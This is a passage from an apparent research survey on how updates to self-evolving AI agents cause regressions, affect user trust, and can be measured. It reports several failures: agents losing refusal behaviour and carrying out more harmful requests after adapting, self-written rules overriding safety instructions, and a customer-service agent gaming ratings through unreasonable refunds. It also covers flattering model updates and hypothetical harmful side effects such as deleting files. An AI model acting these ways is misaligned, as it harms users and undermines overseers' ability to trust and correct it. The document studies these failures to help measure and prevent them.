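In an agent with only two settings, suppose the old loss has a curvature of 10 along one and 0.1 along the other. If g has length 1 and η is 0.1, an update along the sharply curved setting raises the old loss by ½ × 0.01 × 10 = 0.05. An update of the same size along the flatter setting raises it by 0.0005, a hundredth as much. Doubling the step would quadruple either increase. But a limit on update size would allow both updates or block both, even though only the first does much harm.

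The result assumes that the old settings are at a minimum of the old loss. If they aren't, the slope term is usually the larger one for a small step, and the old loss falls when the old and new tasks pull the settings in the same direction. Yu and colleagues likewise note that interference can be weak or even beneficial when the tasks rely on the same abilities.

The derivation fits weights better than prompts and code. Training can change a weight by a tiny amount, but a rule that blocks submission has no equally small version. Yu and colleagues apply the idea to all four channels. For text it works as an analogy, in which an edit does harm when it changes something the old tasks depend on.

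### Loss of safety behaviour

An agent that refused harmful requests and checked before sharing private information may also stop doing so after an update. A score based on completed tasks doesn't measure these regressions. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) and *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gave agents harmful requests after the agents had adapted to ordinary, harmless work.

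| What the agent adapted to | What changed | Measure | Before | After | Study |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bug fixing | Memory | Refused to write harmful code | 99.4% | 54.4% | Shao and colleagues |
| Short programming tasks | Workflow | Refused to write harmful code | 36.3% | 5.6% | Shao and colleagues |
| Web tasks, with GPT-4o | Memory | Carried out harmful requests | 37% | 50% | Zhao and colleagues |
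| Web tasks, with Claude 4.5 Sonnet | Memory | Carried out harmful requests | 17% | 23% | Zhao and colleagues |

The bug-fixing agent's refusal rate fell by 45 percentage points, while the share of requests for which it produced harmful code rose by only 20 points, from 0.6% to 20.6%. In the workflow case, the new design generated three answers and picked one. Shao and colleagues found that it tended to pick more detailed answers, which were often more dangerous.

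Zhao and colleagues tested seven models on three sets of harmful requests, and the share carried out rose in all 21 comparisons. That consistency makes chance an unlikely explanation, even though Claude's six-point rise could be chance on its own. When they replaced the retrieved notes with extra instructions of the same length, GPT-4o carried out 38% of the harmful web requests, compared with 51% when it had notes gathered during use, so the increase came from the content of the notes and not the longer prompt.

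Their explanation is that the agent learns from notes on completed tasks how to proceed, but learns little about when to stop. Some of the apparent decline in safety reflects greater competence. In the household tests, 18% to 39% of the switches from safe to unsafe happened mainly because the notes corrected the agent's output format, and the agent had previously been safe only because it couldn't complete the task. Adding notes about refusals lowered the rate of harmful behavior, but the agent then succeeded less often on harmless tasks.

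The speed of the decline also varies. Shao and colleagues found that the safety of models training themselves on coding problems declined gradually over 200 steps. A simulated customer-service agent with a growing memory behaved well until around round 60, then deteriorated suddenly. Shortly before, it had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating, and from then on it treated refunds as the way to get good ratings. This was a single run with ten test questions at each check, so it shows that a sudden collapse can happen but not how often.

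Shao and colleagues also found that, across eight models, agents created or reused tools unsafely in an average of 65.5% of 25 test cases. They report no comparison with agents that didn't keep their tools, so this figure doesn't show whether keeping tools made agents less safe.

*SEABench* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) paired each self-updating personal assistant with an identical one that couldn't update itself. The updating assistants completed 47.2% of the later test tasks, against 35.7% for the fixed ones. They also behaved unsafely in 316 of 720 tests. The fixed assistants never did, because the researchers searched for tests in which the fixed assistant stayed safe and the updated one did not.

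A fairer count includes all 3,435 attempts made during the search. The updated assistants were unsafe in 1,105 of them and the fixed ones in 833. In 514 attempts only the updated assistant was unsafe, and in 242 only the fixed one was. The updated assistant was therefore unsafe in about 20% of the 2,602 attempts that the fixed one handled safely. This rate probably still overstates the problem in ordinary use, because the search kept revising tasks to bring out failures in the updated assistant, and some of the differences will be variation between runs.

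### When old tasks held up or improved

Losses are common in these studies but not inevitable. In one of Chen and colleagues' streams, the agent moved from science experiments in a text-based world to tool use and then to databases. Under GEPA and ReasoningBank, no kind of task scored lower at the end of the stream than at the end of its own block. The science score kept rising after the science block ended, from 4.7 to 7.5 points above its starting level under GEPA and from 1.9 to 5.3 under ReasoningBank. GEPA added new sections to its prompt for each new kind of task and kept all six science sections word for word.

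The tasks in this stream were very different from one another, so there was little reason for new rules to replace old ones. Even so, after the science block, GEPA's score on the tool-use tasks was 5.5 points below its starting level, and it recovered only once the agent began to practise them. Over the same stream, Meta-Harness lost about half of its science gain, falling from 8.9 to 4.4 points above its starting level.

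Averaged over their four streams, the three methods finished 1.4 to 3.7 points above the starting agent. Only the stream that moved between three databases ended with almost no gain or a small loss. *SEAGym* (Zheng, Xue and colleagues, 2026) found similar transfer when AHE evolved a harness on terminal tasks and on maths and physics questions. The harness improved on unseen tasks of the same kinds and on questions about computer science and engineering. This is evidence about new tasks more than old ones, but it shows that some harness edits help well beyond the tasks that prompted them.

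Mixing the tasks together, so that the agent never goes long without seeing each kind, did not prevent forgetting in GEPA. When Chen and colleagues shuffled the four kinds of task into one stream, GEPA's final gain fell from 5.8 points to 0.9, and its scores on both databases ended lower than they started. The four kinds of task still had to share the limited space in one prompt.

### How edits to a harness break working tasks

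The most common fault is a rule that suits the task it came from but is then applied to every task. The database instructions in the global prompt and the submission checks that stopped coding agents from fixing bugs were both rules of this kind. *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (2026) describes another, in which GPT-5.6 Sol added a step that shortened the agent's history during long tasks. On simulated banking tasks, this step deleted the customer's requests, and the agent's first run scored lower than the unmodified version.

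Das and colleagues traced many of the safety failures to unsafe rules that took priority over the assistant's original safety instructions. These rules often contained words such as "always" or "all future". Unsafe behaviour was most common after updates to tools and skills, occurring in 55.8% of the selected tests, compared with 38.8% for instruction files and 37.1% for memory. One assistant wrote a tool that hid private details only if the caller asked it to, so any later call without that request exposed them. A reviewer reading the assistant's reasoning might miss this fault, because it was in the tool's default setting.

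Limited space causes a different kind of loss, in which new material replaces old. The 30-skill bank is a direct example, but a prompt can lose material even when nothing forces the agent to shorten it. In the stream that began with databases, GEPA condensed seven sections of database advice from 3,386 characters to one section of 1,034 when the tool-use tasks arrived. By the end of the stream, the second database's four-point gain had disappeared. The first database kept six points of its seven-point gain, although its share of the prompt had fallen from 100% to under 15%. The amount of text that survives is therefore a poor guide to how much ability remains, since a short summary can be enough if it keeps the instructions that matter.

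Edits can also contradict each other. BFCL-Miss rewards asking before acting and BFCL-Base penalises it, so a global prompt has trouble holding both policies unless it specifies when each applies. In a stream with only these two kinds of task, GEPA first taught the agent to ask, and its BFCL-Miss score rose 15.5 points above the start. On the BFCL-Base block that followed, the agent learned to act at once. The share of BFCL-Miss tasks in which it asked for the missing detail then fell from 29.8% to 11.2%, and its BFCL-Miss score fell 13 points. The final agent still scored 2.5 points above the original, so whether the drop counts as a regression depends on which earlier version is the reference.

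Meta-Harness seemed to avoid such reversals in that stream, but mainly because it stopped changing. It accepts an edit only if the edit raises the score on validation tasks of the current kind, and this check rejected at least half of its proposals. When Chen and colleagues removed the check, the combined measure of damage to other kinds of task rose from 0.5 to 5.5 points.

Some edits conflict only after several have accumulated. *Sports Agent* (2026), on a self-updating system for analysing sports data, warns that edits can each be useful and still conflict when combined. In *HarnessX* (2026), a check allowed two attempts at each task and rejected any edit that broke even one previously solved task. On a customer-service benchmark, five edits of the same type passed in a row, and the sixth brought a 14% drop. *HarnessX* attributes this to interactions between the edits that had been present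 all along but were each time too small for the check to detect.

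## What new errors do to users' trust and decisions

Users tend to stop checking tasks that an agent has long done well, so they may miss the errors an update introduces there.

### How people learn where to rely on a system

Most users never see an agent's test results. They build a mental model of the agent by trying it on some jobs and seeing how the work turns out. An accurate mental model leads to calibrated trust, meaning that they rely on the agent in each kind of case about as much as its reliability there justifies.

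People can't try a model on every kind of task, so they also guess how well it will do. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (2024) studies how seeing a language model answer one question changes what people expect on others. Their guesses were predictable, but the models' abilities did not always match them. When mistakes had serious consequences, more capable models could do worse than less capable ones on the tasks people chose to give them.

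To learn how much to trust a system, users also need to find out whether it was right. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants discussed two-choice reasoning questions with a chatbot. For some participants, the chatbot built up a record of always arguing for the right answer, and for others, the wrong one. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, the chatbot with the good record persuaded them 67% of the time and the one with the bad record 21%. Without that feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, and the chatbot's record made no reliable difference.

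People in an earlier trial had answered only 47% of the questions correctly, about what guessing would give, so participants had little chance of spotting bad advice unaided. Someone who knows their company's invoices would be better at this, but many people use an agent for work they can't easily check.

In *Learning to Trust* (2026), participants used an AI's stated confidence to judge whether its answers were correct. They improved with practice, even when the confidence scores were systematically distorted or inverted. People can therefore learn to account for a consistent distortion, but an update can change the pattern after they have learned it.

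### A more accurate system and a worse decision

Bansal and colleagues illustrate the problem with a doctor who uses an AI system to predict which patients will return to hospital after discharge. Microsoft's *Creating better AI partners* (2019) retells the example with a diagnosis system. The system is 95% accurate, and the doctor has found it most helpful with older patients. An update raises its accuracy to 98% but, without the doctor knowing, introduces new errors on those patients.

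This can lead to worse decisions. In an invented example with 1,000 patients, the old system makes no errors on the 100 who are elderly. The doctor accepts its predictions for the elderly patients and checks the others carefully enough to catch every error.

| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Errors on 100 elderly patients | 0 | 20 |
| Errors on 900 other patients | 50 | 0 |
| Accuracy over all patients | 95% | 98% |
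| Wrong decisions if the doctor's habits stay the same | 0 | 20 |

The doctor makes 20 more wrong decisions after the update, even though the system makes 30 fewer errors. A doctor who knew about the change would check the predictions for elderly patients and accept the rest. That would bring wrong decisions back to zero and cut checks from 900 to 100, so the new version is better, but only for a doctor who has learned where it fails.

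Even a doctor who notices that an update has changed a system's answer may not know what to do about it. *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (Hatherley, 2025) describes a doctor who enters the same findings for two matching patients, one before an update and one after, and gets two different diagnoses. The newer diagnosis isn't necessarily right, and the doctor can't see why the system changed its answer, a problem Hatherley calls "update opacity".

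The same disagreement can arise between two hospitals if each copy of the system learns from its own patients. Self-updating agents seem especially likely to diverge, since each one adapts to its own recent work. A user familiar with one copy could then misjudge another.

### The CAJA experiment

Bansal and colleagues used CAJA, an online game set on an assembly line, to test the effect of an update. In each of 150 rounds, a player saw an object and an AI's recommendation on whether it was defective, but not the correct label. The player could accept the recommendation or have the answer worked out instead. Accepting a correct recommendation earned money, accepting a wrong one lost several times as much, and having the answer worked out earned nothing. The AI's mistakes followed a pattern in the objects' visible features, so players could learn which recommendations to accept.

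At round 75, the AI's accuracy rose from 80% to 85%. Some players got a version whose errors followed the same pattern as before. Others got a version with a new error pattern that was compatible with what they had learned. The rest got an incompatible version, which made errors on objects that the old AI had handled correctly. Players with the incompatible version scored worse than the researchers estimated they would have with no update. Players with compatible updates benefited from the higher accuracy.

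A simple calculation shows how large the effect can be. Say a correct acceptance earns 4 cents, a wrong one costs 16, and working out the answer earns nothing. A player who knows exactly where the 80% version fails accepts the other 80% of its recommendations and earns an average of

0.80 × 4 = 3.2 cents a round

In the worst case, all the errors of the 85% version fall on objects this player has learned to accept. The player still accepts 80% of the recommendations, but now 15% of all rounds end in a costly mistake:

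0.65 × 4 − 0.15 × 16 = 0.2 cents a round

Once the player has learned the new pattern, the average rises to 0.85 × 4 = 3.4 cents, slightly more than before the update. Until then, almost all the earnings disappear after the update, even though the AI has become more accurate.

The game is a favourable setting for finding this effect because its errors followed a rule that players could learn within 75 rounds. In the language-model comparisons, regressions were often scattered, and a question's subject explained little about whether its answer changed. Users who never found a clear pattern in the old errors have less of a mental model that an update could make wrong. The players were also paid online workers sorting imaginary objects, whereas a doctor might recognise a strange prediction from medical knowledge.

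The "no update" score is extrapolated from earlier rounds, so its accuracy depends on how the players would have kept learning. The comparison between compatible and incompatible updates is more reliable, because real players produced both sets of scores.

Players also recovered as they learned the new pattern. Hatherley points out that in medicine this relearning period could endanger patients. A self-updating agent, such as the personal assistant that retrains its adapter every night, could also change again before its user has adjusted to the last change.

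### Whether users notice a change

Users of a commercial system may have less information than players of the CAJA game, who could see their losses mounting. Providers often change deployed models without explicitly notifying users, according to research cited in *Silent Updates* (2026).

Mohanty, Lim and Luther (2025), in *What Lies Beneath?*, tested whether people can detect such a change. They asked 252 participants to identify people in portraits from the American Civil War. For each portrait, a facial recognition model returned a ranked list of possible matches. Each participant ran eight searches, and the website randomly chose a 2017 model or a 2021 model for each one. After every search but the first, participants had to say whether the model was the same as last time.

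Participants were right 48.87% of the time, about the same as chance. They answered "different" in 57% of cases where the model had changed and 62% of cases where it had not. Mohanty and colleagues conclude that participants were better at noticing change than continuity, but a simpler reading is that they tended to answer "different" whether or not the model had changed. Consecutive searches usually involved different portraits, which would have made the results look different even with the same model.

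The old model returned an average of 378 results per search and the new one 20, and participants saw both counts on the website when asked for the comparison. For some participants, the researchers also delayed one model by about 12 seconds. Neither difference significantly affected whether participants thought the model had changed. They judged this mainly by how accurate each set of results had seemed.

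The newer model still helped them. They found 62.64% of the correct matches in its results, compared with 56.05% for the old model. Their precision, the share of their chosen matches that were correct, stayed at about 81%. When the results contained no correct match, they wrongly picked a result at about the same rate with either model.

Mohanty and colleagues call the improvement minimal, but these figures probably understate it because they count only matches the model had already retrieved. In their benchmark, the new model retrieved 76% of the correct matches and the old one 54%. Multiplying these retrieval rates by the earlier figures suggests that people using the new model found about 48% of all matches, compared with 30% for the old one. This estimate is rough because it assumes the benchmark rates apply to the participants' searches.

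With the new model, participants also spent about 17 seconds less on each search and looked through 12 fewer results. They rated its accuracy higher without knowing which model it was. Merely believing that the model had changed made almost no difference to their behaviour.

These results are compatible with the CAJA experiment. Because the model could change with every search, participants had no chance to form habits that an update could disrupt. The results show that a better model can help people who don't notice the improvement, but not how an update affects someone who has relied on the old model for months.

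A smaller study by the same researchers came closer to that situation. Ten regular users of Civil War Photo Sleuth, a website for identifying such portraits, spent two weeks comparing the old and new models on ten photographs each. They knew which model was which, but not how the models differed. They preferred the new model for 54 photographs, the old one for 27 and both equally for 19. In one search, a face that the old model ranked second was missing from the new model's results. The user could see this regression only because the old model was still available.

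The users knew that there was a new model, but they didn't have an accurate idea of what had changed. Some thought the new model paid more attention to eyes and ears, and one suspected that it was reading text in the images. One user found the old model slower, although both took the same time. Announcing an update without describing it may therefore leave people with a new understanding of the system that is also wrong.

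### Trust that stays too high

People may also assume that an update is an improvement, especially when they helped produce it. *Assessing Policy Updates* (Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat, 2025) studied 280 people training an agent to collect coloured balls on a grid while avoiding lava. In each of five rounds, a participant watched the agent and corrected its moves. The system then proposed a replacement that better matched the corrections, and most participants chose whether to adopt it after watching the old and new versions play side by side. All of them knew that an update could make the agent worse.

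When the update had made the agent worse over a set of 18 boards, participants who watched the old and new versions on the board they had just corrected chose the better version 42.0% of the time. Participants who instead watched them on a board where the two versions' scores differed most chose correctly 72.7% of the time. When the update had improved the agent, the two groups chose correctly about equally often.

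The group that did worse saw the most natural demonstration. A user who corrects an agent will usually want to see whether it now gets that task right. It often does, but that is weak evidence about other tasks. Participants found the two demonstrations about equally satisfying, so their satisfaction didn't indicate that one was much less informative. Solomon and colleagues could pick the revealing board because they had a scoring rule for every board. A developer would need a good set of test cases to do the same.

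Trust can also stay too high because people often don't revise their beliefs when new evidence arrives, or at least don't report doing so. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *The Belief Update Gate*, reanalysed an experiment in which 240 people each completed 30 tasks involving grammar, travel planning and questions about images. On each task, participants decided whether to use an AI's answer, learned whether it was correct, and then rated from 0 to 100 how likely the AI was to be right in future. In 67.3% of cases, they did not change their rating.

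On average, the ratings moved about half as far as a statistical benchmark implied (a slope of 0.494, where 1 would be a full response). This average combines many ratings that did not change with a smaller number that responded almost fully, so it doesn't show that people respond weakly to all evidence. Among the ratings that did change, the slope was 0.949, though this figure is partly a product of selection because it excludes every rating that stayed the same.

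Participants whose ratings never changed may still have changed their beliefs. They may have rounded their answers, got tired of moving the slider or thought a small change not worth reporting. But their final ratings were an average of 29.5 points from the AI's true accuracy, compared with 21.1 points for the other participants, although both groups had started at about the same distance.

Biswas and colleagues distinguish three ways learning from feedback can fail. A person's reported belief may not change, may change too little, or may change without affecting how much the person relies on the system. Because of this third failure, surveys are a doubtful way to check how users respond to an update. Wang and Yin (2023), in *Watch Out for Updates*, found a similar pattern when an update changed how an AI explained its recommendations. The new explanations could change people's stated trust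 and satisfaction, but not their tendency to follow the advice. To learn whether people have adjusted to an update, a team needs to look at what they accept and what they check.

### Trust that falls too far

A short run of bad answers can have the opposite effect. Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues (2023), in *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty*, showed people 60 questions, each with a simulated AI's answer and its confidence. Participants judged whether the answer was correct, bet up to 10 cents on their judgement and then learned the result. The questions had fictional premises, so nobody could look up the answers.

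The AI was normally right about 70% of the time, and its confidence was a useful guide to when it was right. For one group of participants, it gave five wrong answers in a row with high confidence, starting at question 11, and then returned to normal for the remaining 45 questions. After the bad run, these participants bet less than a control group that never saw it, and they earned about 4.0 cents per question, compared with the control group's 5.3. From question 41 onward, they had recovered most of their ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, judging 90% correctly against the control group's 92%, but they still bet an average of 5.3 cents against 6.8.

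Dhuliawala and colleagues also varied the number of confident errors.

| Confident errors in a row | Estimated change in average bet (cents) | Later earnings (cents) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 207 |
| 1 | −0.5 (could be chance) | 188 |
| 3 | −0.8 | 193 |
| 5 | −1.4 | 158 |
| 7 | −1.2 | 147 |
| 9 | −0.9 | 118 |

The drop in betting was largest after five errors, but earnings mostly kept falling as the number of errors increased. Five correct answers given with low confidence also lowered bets, though less than five confident errors did. They reduced later earnings almost as much as those errors, to 4.2 cents per question.

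A user whose agent suddenly fails at a few familiar tasks after an update would see something similar, though the experiment did not test updates. If the user reacts the same way, they might keep avoiding the agent or checking its work more than necessary even after undoing the update has restored it. How long this would last is unclear, because the whole game took about seven minutes and the experiment shows only that trust stayed low for the rest of that session.

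Caution after an error can be rational. Someone who has just seen an agent make five confident mistakes has good reason to suspect that more are coming, and only further experience can show that the problem has passed. Frequent updates give users more reason to stay cautious, because last week's good results may have come from a version that has since been replaced.

### The protests over GPT-4o

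Evidence from outside the laboratory is harder to interpret. On 7 August 2025, OpenAI made GPT-5 the default model in ChatGPT and removed the previous default, GPT-4o, for most users. Many protested under the hashtag #Keep4o, and within days the company brought GPT-4o back as an option. It retired the model from ChatGPT in February 2026, this time with about two weeks' notice, according to *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026).

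Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, analysed 1,482 English-language posts from the first days of the protest. About 13% described dependence on GPT-4o for work or other practical tasks, and about 27% described attachment to it as a companion or friend. These figures include the 6.3% of posts that expressed both, so 99 posts described only practical dependence and 309 described only attachment.

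The practical complaints fit the idea of a broken mental model. Users described learning GPT-4o's quirks and how to phrase requests, then building routines around its output. One creative professional called its sudden removal "a huge blow to business". Even if GPT-5 could do each task as well, these people would have had to revise their prompts and relearn which results needed checking.

Some users went further, describing GPT-5 as less creative and less reliable for complex work. The posts can't establish whether it was, because they don't compare both models on the same tasks. They also came from only 381 accounts, all using a protest hashtag, so the percentages are weak evidence about ChatGPT users in general.

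Users can also lose a warm, familiar style they were attached to, even when the new model's answers are just as correct. That can be a real loss, and for some creative work the style is part of the job, but a regression suite that checks only whether tasks succeed would not detect it. Wu reports that OpenAI later acknowledged that some users had needed more time to move their existing uses to a new model, and that some preferred GPT-4o's conversational style.

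How much users like a model's manner is also a poor guide to how much they should trust it. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it made the model too flattering and agreeable. In experiments by Jones and colleagues, flattery was the strategy most closely associated with successful persuasion.

New models don't usually provoke a backlash on this scale. Rahimzadeh, Zhauniarovich and Zannettou (2026), in *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement*, studied Reddit posts about AI systems between October 2022 and December 2025. They found a backlash around GPT-5 and a recovery around its successor, GPT-5.1. Around Anthropic's releases, the share of positive posts rose by an average of 3.0 percentage points and the share of negative posts fell by 4.4. But a well-received release may still contain regressions, because people don't post about errors they haven't noticed.

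### Too much trust and too little at the same time

A single update can leave the same person trusting a system too much in some cases and too little in others, so an overall measure of trust may be misleading.

*Learning to Trust* measures calibration separately at each level of the AI's stated confidence, by comparing how often the AI was right with how often participants believed it. The same method works for kinds of case:

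calibration error = sum over kinds of case of (share of cases) × |actual accuracy − believed accuracy|

In the example of the 1,000 patients, the doctor had learned that the old system was right about all the elderly patients and about 850 of the 900 others, or 94.4%. The update changed these figures to 80% and 100%. If the doctor's beliefs stay the same, the calibration error is

0.1 × |80 − 100| + 0.9 × |100 − 94.4| = 2 + 5 = 7 percentage points

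All 20 wrong decisions involve elderly patients, for whom the doctor overestimates the system's accuracy by 20 points. This is a reason to give new errors more weight where people rely on the system most. A survey about the system as a whole would miss the problem, because the doctor would estimate its overall accuracy at 95%, when it is now 98%. That result would suggest that the doctor should trust the system a little more, which is good advice only for the 900 other patients, where the doctor is now making checks that find nothing.

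## Choosing a measure of compatibility

Researchers have proposed several measures that reduce a case-by-case comparison to a single number, and the same update can look mild on one and serious on another. In the running example, both versions pass 760 of the 1,000 tasks and both fail 110. Of the remaining 130, the candidate fixes 90 and breaks 40.

### Breaks as a share of what used to work

The compatibility score, which Bansal and colleagues proposed in 2019, is the share of the old version's successes that the new version keeps:

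compatibility score = passed by both / passed by the old version = 760/800 = 0.95

It suits a decision about existing users, who want to know how much of what worked yesterday still works today.

The negative flip rate instead measures the 40 broken tasks, either as a share of all tasks (4%), as in Yan and colleagues, Xie and colleagues, and Echterhoff and colleagues, or as a share of the tasks that used to pass (5%), as in Sheng and Lu. The second figure is one minus the compatibility score. The all-tasks rate is better for estimating how many new failures a whole workload will produce, and it can be subtracted directly from the rate of fixes. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (Zhang, 2026) uses it for that reason. One method of teaching an image-reading model to decline unanswerable questions lowered its accuracy on ordinary questions by only 0.37 percentage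 points, but the model got 62 questions wrong that it had previously answered correctly and corrected 41 others.

The choice of denominator doesn't matter if the old version passes every task in the suite, because the two rates are then the same. Xie and colleagues suggest that a team could build its suite from critical use cases, and the old version might pass all of them.

Bansal and colleagues remark that the compatibility score is 0 if all the new version's errors are new. Their formula gives a different result. If all 150 of the candidate's failures fell on tasks that the old version passed, the candidate would still keep 650 of the 800, a score of 0.81. The score reaches 0 only if the new version fails everything the old one got right. In general, when the two accuracies add up to at least 1,

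lowest possible score = (old accuracy + new accuracy − 1) / old accuracy = (0.80 + 0.85 − 1) / 0.80 = 0.81

A score of 0.81 may sound respectable, but here it would describe the least compatible update possible at that accuracy.

### How many of the current errors are new

Srivastava, Nushi and colleagues (2020), in *An Empirical Analysis of Backward Compatibility in Machine Learning Systems*, add a measure that starts from the new version's errors. Error compatibility is the share of those errors that the old version also made:

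error compatibility = failed by both / failed by the new version = 110/150 = 0.73

So over a quarter of the failures a user now meets are new (0.04/0.15 = 0.27). Cai, Mansimov and colleagues (2022) report this share directly in *Measuring and Reducing Model Update Regression in Structured Prediction for NLP*, where they call it the "negative flip impact".

Error compatibility is most useful when the new version is nearly perfect. If a candidate passed 990 of 1,000 tasks and its ten failures were all new, its compatibility score would be 0.99 and its error compatibility 0. People and programs that had adapted to the old errors would encounter only unfamiliar ones. Srivastava and colleagues describe a finance department that catches fake receipts with a list of spoofed names such as "G00gle llc." An update makes the text-reading software more accurate overall, but the software now reads those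 zeros as letters, so the fake name no longer matches the list.

However, error compatibility is a poor target. If the candidate also fixed 60 of the 110 tasks that both versions fail, it would be a better agent and would break no additional tasks. Its error compatibility would still fall from 0.73 to 50/90, or 0.56, because fewer old errors would remain.

Both scores count the same new errors, so published values can be checked against each other. Srivastava and colleagues retrained a credit-risk classifier on the same data with new random seeds. They report an average accuracy of 70.5% for both versions, a compatibility score of 94.5% and an error compatibility of 78.3%. The compatibility score implies that new errors make up 3.9% of all cases (5.5% of 70.5%), while the error compatibility implies 6.4% (21.7% of 29.5%). The two shares should be equal, so at least one of the reported figures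 must contain a mistake or follow a different definition.

### When the old version was weak

An update can introduce few new errors if the old version passed few tasks. The table compares the running example with an update from a much weaker version, which passed 100 tasks. Both candidates pass 850.

| | Old version passed 800, update breaks 40 | Old version passed 100, update breaks 5 |
|---|---|---|
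| Compatibility score | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Negative flip rate, all tasks | 4% | 0.5% |
| Error compatibility | 0.73 | 0.97 |
| Relative negative flip rate | 0.33 | 0.33 |

The all-tasks rate and error compatibility both make the second update look far safer, only because its predecessor was so bad. The compatibility score doesn't change. Neither does the relative negative flip rate, which Yan and colleagues introduced to compare updates at different levels of accuracy. It divides the all-tasks rate by the rate that would result if the two versions failed independently of each other:

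relative rate = negative flip rate / (old accuracy × new error rate) = 0.04 / (0.80 × 0.15) = 0.33

In other words, the candidate fails 5% of the tasks that used to pass and 15% of tasks overall, a third as often.

This adjustment can make an improvement look smaller. Yan and colleagues found that upgrading to a 50-layer network caused new errors on about a quarter fewer images than retraining the 18-layer one. The relative rates were only about a tenth apart, at 27% for the upgrade and 30% for the retraining, so most of the apparent gain in compatibility came from the larger network's higher accuracy.

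Even so, neither the compatibility score nor the relative rate fully resolves the objection. A weak agent probably passes mostly easy tasks, and keeping 95% of those is easier than keeping 95% of a strong agent's successes. Reporting the score separately for easy and hard tasks would show the difference.

### Any change in the output

Churn is the share of cases on which the two versions give different outputs, whether right or wrong. *Predictive Churn with the Set of Good Models* (Watson-Daniels, du Pin Calmon and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of two classifiers that are 90% and 91% accurate. Their churn could be anywhere from 1% to 19%. The upper limit is the sum of the two error rates, and *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions* (2021) proves that this bound holds in general.

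In the running example, the 90 fixes and 40 breaks make churn at least 13%. If the candidate also gives a different wrong answer on 30 of the 110 tasks that both versions fail, churn is 16%. It could be higher if tasks have several acceptable answers.

Researchers disagree about whether a change from one wrong answer to another matters. *Backward-Compatible Prediction Updates* (Träuble, von Kügelgen and colleagues, 2021) assigns it no penalty. Echterhoff and colleagues argue that users may have learned to cope with a particular mistake, so they count every case where the new version is wrong and its answer has changed. That count would include 70 tasks here, or 7%. The stricter count seems right where people have a workaround. If an agent always leaves the tax field blank, a clerk knows to fill it in, but may not notice when a new version enters the wrong amount.

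Unlike the other measures, churn can be measured without knowing the right answers, because a team only has to run both versions on recent requests and count the differences. It also suits decisions where a change is itself a problem, as when a lender approves an applicant one month and rejects the same application the next. But churn counts fixes as well as new errors. In the example, 90 of the 130 tasks whose result changed were fixes, so a team that tried to minimise churn would give up improvements.

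### All users or one group

Bansal and colleagues call an update globally compatible if the new version is right in every case where the old one was right. An update is locally compatible with a particular user if this holds in those cases where the user trusted the old version. A globally compatible update is therefore locally compatible with every user. An update that breaks 40 tasks is not globally compatible, but it may be locally compatible with a user who never relied on the agent for any of them.

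The compatibility score can't show who is affected. Suppose 80 of the 800 tasks that used to pass are payroll tasks, and the payroll staff trust the agent with all of them. Two candidates each break 40 tasks:

| | Payroll tasks kept | Other tasks kept | All tasks kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate A | 76 of 80 (0.95) | 684 of 720 (0.95) | 760 of 800 (0.95) |
| Candidate B | 40 of 80 (0.50) | 720 of 720 (1.00) | 760 of 800 (0.95) |

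Candidate B breaks nothing for anyone else, but half the work that the payroll staff hand over no longer gets done correctly.

To calculate a local score, a team needs to know what each user trusts. Bansal and colleagues suggest global compatibility for systems with many users, because tracking every user's mental model may be too difficult. As a compromise, a team can calculate a score for each group of users, based on the kinds of output those users accept without checking.

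The same calculation works for any subset of tasks, including those that the previous update fixed. Zhang tracked 57 questions, about 1% of the test questions, that the model had just learned to answer in an earlier round of training. The method that lost 62 correct answers overall lost 17 of them on these questions, so a user who had just begun to rely on the new abilities would have lost nearly a third of them.

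### Partial credit, cost and repeated runs

The measures so far assume that each task either passes or fails. When a grader gives partial credit, Echterhoff and colleagues subtract the old grade from the new one for each case and report four numbers: the share of cases that rose, the share that fell, and the average size of each change. For example, if 30% of an agent's reports improve by an average of 0.10 and 20% get worse by an average of 0.05, then

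change in average grade = 0.30 × 0.10 − 0.20 × 0.05 = 0.02

Since any fall counts, however small, a team would normally ignore changes too small to matter to a reader.

How finely the grader divides a task also affects the result. Cai, Mansimov and colleagues replaced one program for analysing sentence structure with another. When they required the whole sentence to be right, 3.84% of sentences went from right to wrong, and these made up 11% of the new program's errors. When they graded each word separately, 2.14% of words went from right to wrong, but these made up 26% of its errors. For an agent, partial credit can hide a failure at the most important step. An agent that completes nine steps of a refund correctly and then pays the wrong person should not score 0.9, so full successes need a separate count.

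An update can also make an agent slower or more expensive on tasks it still passes. Suppose the old version passed 800 tasks, each in under ten minutes, and the new version passes 760 of them but takes more than ten minutes on 60 of those. If a pass requires finishing within ten minutes, the compatibility score drops from 0.95 (760/800) to 0.88 (700/800). A spending limit works the same way. Where there is no natural limit, a team can compare the time or money each task takes under the two versions, using only tasks that both pass, because an agent can also use less of either by giving up early.

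*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) treats consistency across repeated runs as a separate part of reliability and warns that more capable agents aren't automatically more reliable. A measure can include consistency by counting a task as passed only if the agent succeeds in all of k runs. If the agent's chance of success in each run is p, and the runs are independent, its chance of passing is pᵏ. An agent whose success rate on a task falls from 95% to 85% after an update will usually pass a single run both before and after, but its chance of five successes in a row falls from 77% to 44%. This standard suits a job that the agent does unattended every day. If a person picks the best of several drafts, one success in k runs is enough, which has a probability of 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

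### Side effects and open-ended work

An agent can reach the right result by harmful means, such as deleting someone's files to free up space for a report. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) therefore recommends measuring everything an agent does during a task, as well as the final result. A team can define a pass as reaching the goal without taking a forbidden action. It should also count new violations on tasks that both versions fail, because comparing only passes and failures would miss them. For example, both versions might give up on a request, but the new one might first email a customer's records to a stranger.

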